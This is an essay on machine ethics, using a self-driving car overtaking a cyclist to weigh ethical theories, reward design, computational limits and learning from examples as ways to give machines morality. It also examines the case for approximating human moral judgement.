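# Ethical theories as machine-learning objectives, and the case for approximating human morality

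## What it means to give a machine morality

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave in morally acceptable ways. It deals with machines that act among people without a person at the controls, and self-driving cars are the most familiar example. Suppose such a car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. Passing would get its passenger there sooner but expose the cyclist to a small extra risk of injury. Waiting would make the passenger late and hold up the traffic behind. The car's training determines what it will do, so someone has to decide beforehand what that training should achieve.

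Experts disagree on the answer. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, put nearly this case to 18 experts on automated vehicles. The passenger has an important meeting, the cyclist rides at half the car's speed, and solid double yellow lines forbid the car to cross into the empty other lane. Some experts predicted that the car would stay behind the cyclist because its makers program it to obey traffic law. Only the expert with a legal background explicitly said it should. Several others thought it should cross the lines and pass. Some of them pointed out that a car following closely makes a cyclist uncomfortable, and others that it disrupts traffic and so creates other risks. One expert remarked that a car that prioritized zero risk might never move.

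Krügel and Uhl (2024) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that even in ordinary traffic, every manoeuvre a car makes shifts risk from some road users to others, as does its position within the lane. Patents held by Google and later Waymo describe software that scores each possible action by adding up the harms it might cause, each multiplied by its probability. Krügel and Uhl note that this does not settle who assigns a value to each harm, or how. The value also depends on whose perspective one takes. In an example from *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), a car overtakes a slower vehicle and cuts in ahead of it. The move may be objectively safe, but the people in the slower vehicle may feel they are in real danger.

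### Four kinds of ethical agent

In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson separate ethics for machines from ethics for the people who use them. A rule against sending driverless taxis out in fog would belong to the ethics of users, while machine ethics concerns the principles or procedures inside the taxi. Machine ethics might also include ordinary product safety, under a broad definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. It overlaps with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Vishwanath and Slavkovik, in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (2025), find that machine ethicists mostly start from moral philosophy, while alignment researchers start from human preferences and look for consensus among them.

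The philosopher James Moor drew the field's best-known classification. Moor (2006), in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, distinguished four kinds of agent, and he illustrated them three years later in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*:

- An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad effects on people, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
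- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples include cash machines, which must pay out the right sum, and aircraft that warn their pilots when the ground is near.
- An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information about many kinds of situation, and can reach a reasonable resolution when principles conflict.
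- A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity for thoughts that are about something). Normal adult humans are the standard case.

Every car is an ethical impact agent, and one with automatic emergency braking is arguably an implicit ethical agent too. A car that represented the danger to a cyclist and the delay to its passenger, and weighed one against the other, would come close to being an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. Moor recommended that research aim for explicit agents, because he thought implicit agents were too modest a goal and full agents too ambitious, at least for the time being.

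Machine learning makes the line between implicit and explicit ethical agents harder to draw. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) calls a machine explicitly ethical if its moral premises appear in its programming or its reasoning. A self-driving car trained by machine learning may contain no such premise. Its designers weighed the moral considerations when they set up the training, and the software contains only a tendency to leave cyclists a certain amount of room. Tolmeijer and colleagues also criticize Moor for never defining "moral agent", and they avoid the term. Others use "artificial moral agent" in a modest sense, for a machine that takes moral considerations into account when it decides. This definition leaves open whether the machine is conscious or responsible for what it does.

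### Acting "as if"

That modest sense fits the aim of *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), in which Allen, Wallach and Smit wanted to get artificial agents to act "as if they were moral agents" and put off the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical. They disagreed with one another about whether computers could have minds, but thought the engineering could go ahead regardless. They compared a machine that ignorantly causes harm to a toaster that catches fire, which nobody blames but which still endangers the people in the house. To minimise harm, a machine has to register the possible harmful consequences of its options and choose accordingly. Moor offers a similar comparison with chess programs, which play well without being aware that they are playing.

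Allen and Wallach's work also gave the usual names to the ways of building such a machine. In the top-down approach, designers write an ethical theory or a set of rules into the software, which then ranks the available actions. Allen and colleagues thought this was difficult because philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions or none, and because every action has endless consequences, which no computer can add up. In the bottom-up approach, the machine learns moral behaviour from examples or experience, somewhat as a child does. They worried that this would be unreliable, since the same process often fails with children. Hybrid machines start with stated principles and learn the rest.

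A top-down designer also has to decide how strict each rule is. Allen and colleagues call a constraint hard if an action must meet it regardless of the reward the action would bring. A soft constraint can give way to other goals. A car that treats double yellow lines as a hard constraint stays behind the cyclist until the lines end, while a car that treats them as a soft constraint may cross them to pass if the reasons are strong enough. Suryana and colleagues found the same split among their experts, some of whom treated traffic law as a strict moral baseline and others as a guideline that safety or fairness could override.

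### Three ethical theories

Utilitarianism holds that the best action is the one that produces the most total well-being, counting everyone it affects, so the car should pass if the benefit to the passenger and the traffic behind outweighs the danger to the cyclist. The comparison is harder when outcomes are uncertain. Krügel and Uhl observe that a utilitarian clearly prefers one certain death to two, but may or may not prefer a one-in-two chance that one person dies to a one-in-three chance that two people die. The first option has fewer expected deaths (0.5 versus about 0.67), but utilitarianism also allows ways of handling uncertainty other than expected value.

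Kantian ethics is a deontological theory, which means it evaluates actions by norms that permit or forbid kinds of act. Immanuel Kant held that one must never treat a person merely as a means to an end. A Kantian would therefore ask whether the car, in squeezing past, endangers the cyclist purely for someone else's convenience. Even a large saving of time would not automatically excuse doing so. The hard part is deciding how much danger is too much, since every car on the road endangers other people a little.

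Virtue ethics evaluates character. Its defenders, who draw on Aristotle, would want the car to drive as a patient and considerate person does. A single manoeuvre reveals little about character, which shows over many journeys and in how a driver treats people who are in the way. Allen and colleagues describe the design problem for this approach as embodying the right tendencies to react, which abstract theoretical knowledge would not supply.

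### How a car learns what to do

Engineers who use machine learning train a policy, a learned rule by which the car picks an action in a given situation, instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. The policy takes in the camera images, the car's speed and the cyclist's position, and outputs steering and braking. To train it, the engineers choose an objective, which is a quantity to maximise or minimise, and an algorithm adjusts the policy accordingly.

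In reinforcement learning the car tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a number after each. The rule that assigns the numbers is the reward function. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, define the objective as the expected total reward over a drive, which in simplified notation is

J(π) = E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T]

where π is the policy, R₁ to R_T are the rewards at successive moments of the drive, and E is the average over all the drives the policy might produce, since traffic varies. Training treats one policy as better than another exactly when its J is higher.

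Some invented numbers show how choosing a reward involves ethics. Suppose the designers award one point for every second saved and deduct 10,000 points for hitting a cyclist. Passing now saves 40 seconds and leads to a collision with probability p, so it scores 40 − 10,000p on average, against zero for waiting. The two options tie at p = 0.004. A car that maximised this reward perfectly would pass whenever it expected fewer than one collision in 250 attempts, which would be monstrous. Raising the penalty to ten million points lowers the threshold to one in 250,000. The learning algorithm will work with either penalty, so someone has to choose. Knox and colleagues recommend checking a reward by finding the risk at which two options score equally and comparing it with the risk that people accept. Most of the published driving rewards they tested failed this check.

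What the designers leave out matters as much. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the simplest safety reward, a penalty for a collision and zero otherwise. Under that rule, a car that brushes past the cyclist's elbow scores the same as one that leaves two metres. Knox and colleagues list many other things a driving reward may need to cover, including obedience to the law, the passenger's experience and the effects on pedestrians and bicyclists. The designer must reduce them all to one number.

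Supervised learning uses examples with answers attached, called training labels. An example might be a few seconds of video from behind a cyclist, labelled "wait" or "pass". The objective is for the policy's answers to match the labels as often as possible, so the ethics comes from whoever wrote the labels. Vishwanath and Slavkovik say that current AI is arguably utilitarian by design because it always maximises or minimises something, but that doesn't seem enough to make it utilitarian. A car trained to match labels written by strict Kantians maximises its accuracy without calculating anyone's well-being.

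Either way, the car will meet situations on the road that its training did not include. Generalisation means performing well in them. A car that has seen only lone cyclists in daylight may handle them perfectly but misjudge one towing a child's trailer at dusk. In *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) reviewed about 100 papers that used one popular driving simulator, and they list generalisation across environments among the open problems.

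### Three targets

Top-down and bottom-up are methods, and neither determines what counts as success. For example, a designer could train the car bottom-up on labels written by utilitarians. Whether a machine needs a complete moral theory or only an approximation of human morality is therefore a question about the goal. The question is also ambiguous, because "human morality" can mean the judgements people actually make or the standard that a competent person reaches.

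A complete moral theory is a set of principles that gives a correct verdict on every case the car could meet. Designers aiming for one would have to know which principles are correct, and those principles would have to settle situations nobody foresaw. The design falls short wherever the principles give no verdict or contradict each other, even if every cyclist and passenger is content with the result.

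If a machine is meant to match the moral judgements people make, designers can measure its success by asking people for theirs. Krügel and Uhl had 1,807 people in Germany each place a self-driving car between two other road users on a screen. The middle position made a collision least likely, yet on average people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, even when they imagined riding in the self-driving car themselves. In the study's preprint, Krügel and Uhl (2022) suggested that a driving algorithm trained on the value judgements of a representative sample could help build consensus. Such an algorithm would learn the sample's mistakes along with its good sense, and somebody would still have to choose which population to sample.

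Human-quality morality means moral decisions about as good as those of a competent person, errors included. It can differ from popular judgement. For example, one expert whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed said that a car should obey the rules at roundabouts even where human drivers routinely ignore them. Regulators already use a standard of this kind for safety. Guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe compare automated vehicles with a model of a "competent and careful" driver, on measures such as the time gap to the vehicle in front. But Suryana and colleagues point out that these tests cover events such as another car cutting in, where everybody benefits if the car avoids a crash. The tests do not settle how a competent driver should weigh conflicting interests, such as those of a slow cyclist and a passenger who is late.

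Moor thought that robots, like people, could be ethically competent without being perfect, and proposed comparing the robots' decisions and justifications with those of good human decision-makers. Allen and colleagues discuss a test in which a judge reads paired descriptions of what a person and a machine did and tries to pick out the machine. They concede that being indistinguishable from humans might be too low a standard.

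The same drive can score differently on each target. Suppose the car crosses the double yellow lines and gets past without incident. Most people surveyed might approve, while a good driving instructor would have waited for the road to widen. The people surveyed and the instructor might never know whether the car acted rightly according to the correct ethical theory.

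## The case for approximating human morality

A driving instructor can teach a pupil when to wait behind a cyclist without knowing which ethical theory is correct. Defenders of approximation think the designers of a self-driving car can do something similar. Several writers have supplied parts of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People mostly act well without a complete moral theory.
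2. Philosophers have not agreed on such a theory.
3. The rival theories agree about most everyday cases.
4. A learning system can approximate a skill that nobody can write down.
5. If designers wait for a finished theory, machines already in use will have no moral guidance.

The conclusion is that designers should train machines to approximate human moral judgement, and should start now. The premises do not entail this, because some third target might be better than either a complete theory or a copy of human judgement.

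### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is easy to accept as a description of daily life. Most drivers wait for cyclists without having read Kant. Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, observes that uncertainty about the nature of morality does not seem to stop anyone from acting. Machines may find this harder. Stenseke argues that people rely on other abilities when they apply moral principles, such as imagination and a grasp of what others believe and want, and that designers cannot assume a machine has them. People also need help from institutions, since even a law that looks simple depends on police to enforce it and courts to interpret it. Drivers behave well partly because other people hoot at them, fine them and take away their licences, so a car trained on human driving would probably need supervision of its own.

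The disagreement in premise 2 is real. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) lists it among the obstacles to writing rules for cars, since someone would have to articulate human morals and people have never completely agreed about right and wrong. People disagree about cases as well as theories, which is a problem for defenders of approximation because they have to choose whose judgement the machine copies. For example, some people think euthanasia is permissible because it reduces suffering, while others think it is wrong to end a life whatever the outcome.

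Voting does not fully solve this. Stenseke cites a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which shows that with three or more options, no voting procedure can always produce a complete ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, preventing any one voter from dictating the result, and keeping the ranking of two options independent of a third. Stenseke adds that this is no reason to give up voting. Formosa and Ryan make a similar point in *Making Moral Machines*, arguing that people regularly make hard decisions despite moral disagreement. They also point to fields with a broad consensus, such as medical ethics and the rules of war. Disagreement therefore makes both projects harder, but it may be less of a problem for a machine that only has to match good practice in one field.

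Several writers support premise 3. Formosa and Ryan note that every plausible theory condemns killing people for fun. Stenseke suspects that moral philosophy suffers from a sampling bias, because people only call a situation "moral" when their intuitions conflict, and overlook the countless occasions when nobody sees anything to discuss. Stenseke also cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that the best versions of three rival theories converge: Kantian ethics, rule consequentialism (follow the rules that would produce the best outcomes) and contractualism (follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject). Stenseke acknowledges that Parfit's claim is controversial.

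However, nobody seems to have counted how often theories agree, and Suryana and colleagues' experts disagreed about an everyday case, the cyclist on the narrow road. Rare disagreements also matter more for machines than for individuals. If, hypothetically, the theories diverged on one manoeuvre in a million, a single driver might hardly ever meet such a case, but a fleet making ten million manoeuvres a day would meet about ten.

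A further problem with premise 3 is that it also supports the other side. If the main theories nearly always agree, a designer could pick any of them and nearly always be right. Designers could also combine them. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* predicts that cars will need two or more theories, and gives radiation safety as a precedent. Radiation exposure must be justified (which the chapter associates with virtue), optimised (utilitarianism) and kept below a dose limit for each individual (deontology).

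Formosa and Ryan support premise 4 with the example of the board game Go. People struggle to write down what an expert player knows, but machines have become expert players anyway. Some philosophers believe that moral knowledge is uncodifiable, meaning that no finite set of rules captures it. If they are right, learning may be the only option. However, the rules of Go determine who has won, so a machine can play itself millions of times and find out which moves work. A car has no comparable way to find out whether it was right to pass the cyclist. Stenseke argues that moral learning in general works only if designers already have a fairly clear measure of success, which means they must already have an answer to the question they hoped the machine would learn to answer. Defenders of approximation reply that human judgements can serve as the measure. In that case the machine learns to match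 people, and whether it learns to act well depends on how good their judgements are.

On premise 5, Wallach and Allen argued that it was "already necessary to start building a kind of functional morality", even if full moral agency was a long way off. But without a moral theory, a car on the road today still has guidance from traffic law, safety engineering and whatever its makers put into its reward function. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) proposes staying close to this kind of guidance. On this view, machines can avoid moral mistakes without moral reasoning if designers build them to cause minimal harm and borrow only some of the structure of moral theories. The ethicists van Wynsberghe and Robbins likewise want designers to concentrate on making machines safe.

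Formosa and Ryan reply that safety is not enough in three kinds of case: when doing nothing would allow harm, when one person's safety conflicts with another's, and when safety conflicts with something else of value, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine. The cyclist case is of the third kind if only the passenger's time is at stake, and of the second kind if the traffic building up behind creates other dangers. So the car needs some way of weighing interests. Another option is to keep the car off the road. Stenseke says that if a feasible machine cannot meet the standards of its intended job, its designers should work on something else.

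Stenseke's own proposal is also more modest than approximating human morality as a whole. Designers would start from a particular practice, such as driving or nursing, and work out what its standards demand of participants. A self-driving car might then imitate a smooth chauffeur who knows the etiquette of local traffic. The five premises support this approach much better than they support a general-purpose moral adviser, because the range of possible actions is limited and people already know roughly what a good chauffeur does.

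### The cost of working out the right answer

Even if philosophers agreed on an ethical theory, a machine would still have to work out what the theory required in time to act. *On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) studies how much computation this takes for problems drawn from consequentialism (the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge actions by their outcomes), deontology and virtue ethics.

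The case for approximating human morality begins with the example of a salad bar. A customer who takes every ingredient that tastes good on its own needs to consider each only once, but may end up with sun-dried tomatoes on pineapple. If ingredients can combine in unpredictable ways, the only sure way to find the best salad is to consider every possible one. With n ingredients there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible salads. Thirty ingredients give 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take about 34 years to consider at one per second. Each extra ingredient doubles the work, which limits how much a faster computer helps. At a billion salads per second, 50 ingredients would take 13 days, and 60 would take more than 36 years.

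Actions can combine like this too. During a hospital fire, it may be a good idea to bring patients down in the lift or to cut off the electricity, but not to do both. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as n² or n³. Stenseke found that most of the problems the ethical theories pose are intractable, and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". An outcome-based theory requires the machine to search through sequences of actions and predict their uncertain effects. A rule-based theory may require vast knowledge to tell whether a rule applies, even though rules seem to need less computation. Virtue ethics moves the computation into learning, which needs time and good examples, and some things take an impractical number of examples to learn.

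This rules out a machine that is guaranteed to find the best action in every case, but it does not show that machines will usually get things wrong, because complexity theory mostly measures the worst case. A car with three possible manoeuvres and five people nearby faces a small instance of the problem. Some of the results also depend on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed solution is easy to check. Most computer scientists believe it, but nobody has proved it.

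Stenseke thinks that human brains have the same limits, and calls this the moral tractability thesis. If it is correct, people who act well must be using shortcuts that work well enough in the situations they usually meet, rather than computing the best action. Premise 1 then looks less like a lucky accident, since any agent with limited time would have to do without the full calculation.

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) uses the theory of computation to argue that machines that learn morality from examples are not moral agents. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Passamonti infers that nobody can guarantee that such a machine will always reach a moral decision, and holds that moral agency requires this guarantee. The inference seems too quick, because Turing's result concerns all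 possible programs, and engineers can easily write particular ones that are certain to stop. For example, they could give a self-driving car half a second to deliberate and have it brake if it has not decided by then. The car would always reach a decision, although not always the best one.

### Bounded Morality

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) formalizes the idea of short cuts. It represents the moral world as a network whose nodes are the people and other entities that matter, with links wherever one directly affects another. An agent with limited resources has to simplify this network and limit how far ahead it looks.

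Moral breadth measures how much of the network the agent represents. It equals the number of entities that the agent treats separately plus the number of links between them. A car that represents the cyclist, its passenger and the driver behind, with one link because the cyclist is holding up the driver, has a breadth of four. Moral depth is the number of steps ahead for which the agent works out the consequences. Moral regret is the value lost by falling short of an ideal agent with no limits:

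regret = M(best plan) − M(chosen plan)

Here M is the total moral value of everything that follows from a plan, with later moments counting for less. Breadth and depth compete for the same resources. In the simplest version of the framework, an agent with breadth b and depth H must satisfy

αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B

where B is the computing budget, α and β are positive constants, and p is at least 1. The first term is the cost of representing the network, and the second is the cost of simulating what happens in it. If the first term is negligible and p = 1, doubling the breadth halves the depth. A car that could follow ten road users and links for twelve steps could follow twenty for only six.

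Kanwal and colleagues illustrate regret with a small model of an online network with two extremists, two moderates and a "connector", the only link between the two camps. A moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation at once but cause resentment, which spreads. The model gives each option a negative score based on the polarisation and disagreement that follow, so scores closer to zero are better.

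| Steps considered | Sanction the extremists only | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator that looks two steps ahead will sanction the connector, because this quickly stops extreme views from reaching the moderates. But the connector's resentment later spreads through the whole network. The regret is about 0.32, the difference between the two scores in the bottom row. Too little breadth can do equal damage. If the moderator groups the extremists and the connector together, it has to treat them alike, so the better option is unavailable however far ahead it looks.

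The numbers come from a toy model, so they do not show how often this happens, but they do show that two agents with identical values can make different choices because one looks further ahead or draws finer distinctions. Kanwal and colleagues therefore treat ethical theories as strategies for different circumstances, though they admit that their descriptions of the theories are caricatures. Utilitarianism uses limited computation for breadth, contractualism examines a few people's objections in depth, and deontology saves effort by ruling out some actions in advance. Virtue ethics does nearly all its computing beforehand, through learning, much as a trained policy does.

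Kanwal and colleagues reject direct imitation of human judgements, although their work may appeal to defenders of approximation. If people's judgements reflect limited attention and memory, a machine that copies them may copy those limits too. A human driver might not notice an ambulance six vehicles back, but there is no reason for a car with better sensors to miss it. Kanwal and colleagues would rather build machines whose moral reasoning expands as their resources grow.

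That recommendation is hard to apply because regret compares a choice with the best possible plan according to M. The framework assumes that M is known, but designers of real cars do not have it, and finding it would require much of what a complete moral theory is supposed to supply. The computational argument shows that a machine must approximate something, but concluding that it should approximate people also requires believing that human judgement is the best available evidence about M.

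### What 95% agreement is worth

An invented example shows how much depends on the quality of human judgement. Suppose a machine gives the same answer as people in 95% of yes-or-no cases, and people are right in 90%. The machine could be right in anywhere from 85% to 95% of cases. Multiplying the two figures, which gives about 86%, is therefore not a reliable way to work out its accuracy.

Take 1,000 cases. People are right in 900 and wrong in 100, and the machine departs from their answer in 50. Since there are only two possible answers, a machine that departs from a right answer gives a wrong one, and a machine that departs from a wrong answer gives a right one. If all 50 departures fall among the 900 cases that people get right, the machine is right in 850. If all 50 fall among people's 100 mistakes, the machine keeps the 900 right answers and adds 50 more, which makes 950. In general,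 if x of the 50 departures correct a human mistake, the number of right answers is

900 − (50 − x) + x = 850 + 2x

If the departures are unrelated to whether people are right, about 5 will correct a mistake, and the machine will be right in about 860 cases.

So a machine trained to match people can become better than they are, but designers can't tell from the agreement rate whether it has. To find out that people are right in 90% of cases, they would need a way to know the right answers without asking people.

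The averages also treat all mistakes alike. Suppose each case is a choice between passing a cyclist and waiting. One machine differs from people only by waiting in 50 cases where it is safe to pass, and another only by passing in 50 cases where that endangers the cyclist. Both agree with people 95% of the time and are right 85% of the time, but only the first should be allowed on the road. A worse machine can even score higher. A third machine that corrected 45 of people's needless waits but added five dangerous passes would be right in 94% of cases. Kanwal and colleagues' regret would distinguish these machines because it measures how bad each mistake is, but somebody has to decide how many needless waits are as bad as one injured cyclist.

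### Leben's alternative

In *Ethics for Robots*, the philosopher Derek Leben (2019) says that engineers should not be copying people. Leben starts from a theory of what morality is for. Self-interested creatures do better if they cooperate, but each is tempted to leave the cooperating to others. Leben argues that moral intuitions evolved to deal with this problem, and that ethical theories are attempts, sometimes unconscious, to clarify and generalise those intuitions. It should then be possible to compare theories by how well they promote cooperation. Leben likens the task to building a bridge, where engineers can draw on many traditions but some bridges are better than others.

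Leben favors contractarianism, based on the work of the political philosopher John Rawls. It leads to the maximin principle, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome for anyone is least bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car cannot avoid a crash. If it swerves left, its passenger has a 99% chance of survival and a pedestrian has 40%. If it swerves right, the chances are 70% and 60%. Swerving left saves more lives on average (1.39 against 1.30), so a utilitarian who counts only lives would choose left. Under maximin, the car should swerve right, because the lowest chance of survival is then 60% instead of 40%. A programmer could write this rule down, and anyone could check whether the car had followed it.

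Leben objects to learning from people because the machine would absorb their faults. People favour those who are familiar or related to them, ignore effects on distant strangers and hold false beliefs about what causes harm. Many societies have raised people to approve of slavery and torture. Restricting the training data to admired figures would not be enough, because a respected citizen of Aristotle's time would probably have owned slaves. Leben told the physicist and podcaster Sean Carroll that machines modelled on the people around them would probably turn out racist and sexist. Someone has to decide which human judgements are worth learning from, and Leben thinks this decision already requires a moral theory.

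Self-interest distorts judgement even in people who accept the right principles. Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* points out that when two duties conflict, people tend to emphasise whichever one justifies what they already wanted to do. A driver who is late for work, for example, may emphasise the duty to keep traffic moving.

Imitation can also leave a machine unable to justify its moral judgements. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) criticizes Delphi, a system trained on a dataset of human judgements, for this. Delphi could judge genocide obligatory, and nobody could determine why because its answers weren't based on an explicit theory.

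Leben argues well that human judgement is faulty, but his case for what should replace it is weaker. Even if morality evolved to support cooperation, it doesn't follow that cooperation is all it should aim at. Babies and animals can offer little cooperation, but most people think it wrong to hurt them. Leben compares moral facts to the fact that smoking is bad for your health, which holds because people share the goal of being healthy. On that account, the rules for robots are only as objective as the shared goal behind them, and Leben tells unconvinced readers that they can treat the book as "cooperation for robots". Choosing contractarianism also means taking sides in the dispute described by premise 2, and if that choice is wrong, every car that follows the rule will make the same mistake.

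Leben also concedes part of the case for approximation, saying in the interview with Carroll that most moral theories do pretty well in normal circumstances, just as classical mechanics works for objects of moderate size and speed. The differences emerge in extreme situations, according to Leben. If so, a car that imitates good drivers may do fine on most journeys, and maximin would matter mainly in emergencies.

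### Careful judgement, or a minimum standard

One reply to Leben is that machines should learn from people's careful judgements instead of their first reactions. *Computational ethics* (2022) builds on reflective equilibrium, a method associated with Rawls in which a person compares judgements about particular cases with general principles and revises either until they fit together. For example, a driver who sees nothing wrong with squeezing past cyclists might resent a lorry that squeezes past the driver's own car. After noticing this conflict, the driver can look for a relevant difference between the cases or change one of the judgements. The Philosophy Now article uses a similar method to refine principles for cases where duties conflict.

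Pooling judgements also helps, at least with random mistakes. If three people are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. But if all three share a prejudice, they will make the same mistakes and the vote will not correct them. This makes Leben's examples awkward for defenders of approximation, since slavery had majority support.

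To remove shared prejudices, defenders can idealise further and ask what people would think if they were impartial and fully informed. Nobody can survey such people, so designers would have to predict their answers, and the prediction would depend on what the designers meant by "impartial". Leben can fairly object that this relies on ethical theory again. Defenders can answer that a few assumptions about what makes a judgement trustworthy are much easier to agree on than a complete moral theory. For example, people with very different moral outlooks can support the rule that judges must step aside from cases in which they have a financial interest.

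Another reply is to treat human quality as a minimum. The car would have to do at least as well as a competent and careful driver, and its designers could improve on that where they had good reason. They could give it wider attention than a person has, as Kanwal and colleagues would like, and remove any favouritism towards its own passenger. Leben's stated aim, a machine that performs morality's function "just as well as humans, if not better", fits this approach. The car could even use maximin to choose among actions that a competent driver would find acceptable.

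A minimum standard has to apply to each kind of mistake separately. Otherwise, a car that endangers cyclists could still pass because it handles roundabouts very well. The standard also needs a test that counts improvements on human judgement as correct. In the invented example, one machine avoided 45 needless waits that people made, and an examiner who graded it against people's answers would mark all 45 as errors.

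## Whether moral judgement can be learned from examples

Defenders of approximation assume that a machine can learn from examples a skill that nobody can write down. In *Virtue and Reason*, John McDowell (1979) argued that morality is such a skill. He describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require of a person, rather like a perceptual ability. A kind person is gentle with people's feelings, but can also tell when one person's right to something matters more than the upset it will cause someone else.

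McDowell argues that however subtle a set of rules for this sensitivity was, cases would turn up in which applying the rules mechanically struck their own author as wrong. This is called the thesis of uncodifiability. For example, a rule that a car must never cross double yellow lines seems sensible until a child falls off a bicycle in front of the car. An exception for emergencies handles that case, but it fails when a lorry is coming the other way, and so on.

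McDowell thinks that ranking people's concerns in advance would fail too. Someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend has seen that the friend's trouble is the fact that matters this evening. On another evening, a good friend might reasonably go to the party. Courage is even harder to put in a formula. When courage requires a person to stay, McDowell says, the danger stops counting as a reason to run away, so the person does not weigh it against the reasons to stay. A reward function that adds up gains and losses does not easily represent this.

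If McDowell is right, there is no complete moral theory that a computer could apply step by step. That is a problem for top-down designers but seems encouraging for bottom-up ones. McDowell observes that people learn to judge from remarkably little teaching. A pupil who is shown what to do in a few cases, with some explanation of why, goes on to handle new cases alone.

### Whether a trained network is just more rules

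The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser drew the opposite lesson in a 2015 argument against autonomous weapons. They argued that machines cannot exercise moral judgement, because computers follow lists of instructions and people cannot codify moral judgement in such a list. They pointed out that even philosophers who believe in moral principles, such as the utilitarian John Stuart Mill, think that applying them takes judgement. They accepted that their premises might be false, but said that if true, they hold for every future machine as well as for today's.

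The premise about computers is the weak one. Engineers who train a policy do write instructions, but these are for adjusting the policy to fit the examples and need not mention morality.

Génova, Moreno and González (2023) argue in *Machine Ethics: Do Androids Dream of Being Good People?* that machine learning ends in mechanical rule-following, just as ordinary programming does. The finished policy is indeed a great many numbers and some arithmetic, which a computer applies mechanically. But nobody could state those millions of numbers as a principle, teach them to a child or offer them as a reason. McDowell rejects the idea that a good person's judgements must follow from a general principle that somebody could formulate. He allows that a physiological mechanism might give scientists good grounds for expecting people to behave in certain ways. If a brain can produce good judgement without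 a rule book, uncodifiability alone doesn't show that an artificial network can't.

### What the examples leave open

A more serious problem for learning comes from another part of McDowell's paper, which borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher asks a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that this is going on in the same way. The first 500 answers fit both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that", so nobody could have told from them which rule the pupil was following.

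Many different rules can fit the same moral examples. Suppose a car reduces every situation to ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether there is a cyclist ahead and whether the road has double yellow lines. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible situations. If an instructor labels 1,000 of them "wait" or "pass", the remaining 24 can be labelled in 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 ways, so that many rules fit all the instructor's labels. The learning algorithm determines which of these rules the car learns, and it may, for instance, favour simple patterns.

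A simple pattern can easily be the wrong one. Suppose all the narrow roads in the instructor's town have double yellow lines and the wide ones don't. The instructor waits on narrow roads because the cyclist has little room, but the car learns to wait because of the lines. It will match the instructor until it reaches a narrow road without lines, where it will squeeze past the cyclist. More examples would help if they included such roads, but to know which examples to collect, the designers need some idea of what the instructor was responding to.

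McDowell thinks we are right to expect other people to go on as we do, but that we misunderstand why. We needn't worry that a pupil taught to add 2 will suddenly start adding 4. He explains this by the nature and way of life that people share, which give them a common sense of which things are alike. Teaching refines that sense, and no formula in the pupil's head guarantees the result. A machine has not grown up among people, so this reason for confidence does not apply to it. It may still generalise well, but while a driving instructor can mostly take for granted that a pupil will draw the right lesson, a machine's designers have to test it in cases where the right lesson and the likely wrong ones would lead to different behaviour.

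### Copying the majority

Génova and colleagues object that ethics does not consist in imitation, and their objection would apply even to a machine that generalised exactly as people do. They distinguish learning by objective, in which a machine can check whether it has succeeded, from learning by imitation, in which it only needs examples of what certain people did or said. Their example of imitation is a program that grades school essays. Its designers can measure spelling, readability and originality, but don't know how much each should count, so the program adjusts the weights until its grades agree with those of expert teachers. The teachers don't have to define literary quality, only say which of two essays is better, and people can compare two courses of action in the same way.

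Génova and colleagues find three faults in this method when it is applied to ethics. First, the only justification for the resulting formula is that it agrees with the people surveyed, which is a poor justification to offer someone the machine has harmed. Second, the people surveyed may be prejudiced, and designers who want to correct for prejudice, whatever the majority thinks, have already accepted that the majority can be wrong. Third, somebody has to decide whom to survey, and designers who leave out sadists have applied a moral standard before collecting any answers.

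All this shows that an action doesn't become right because most people would do it, but it does much less to undermine the idea that people's judgements are useful evidence. The designers need some moral knowledge to leave out the sadists, but very little. A driving school can tell good instructors from dreadful ones without settling any dispute between ethical theories.

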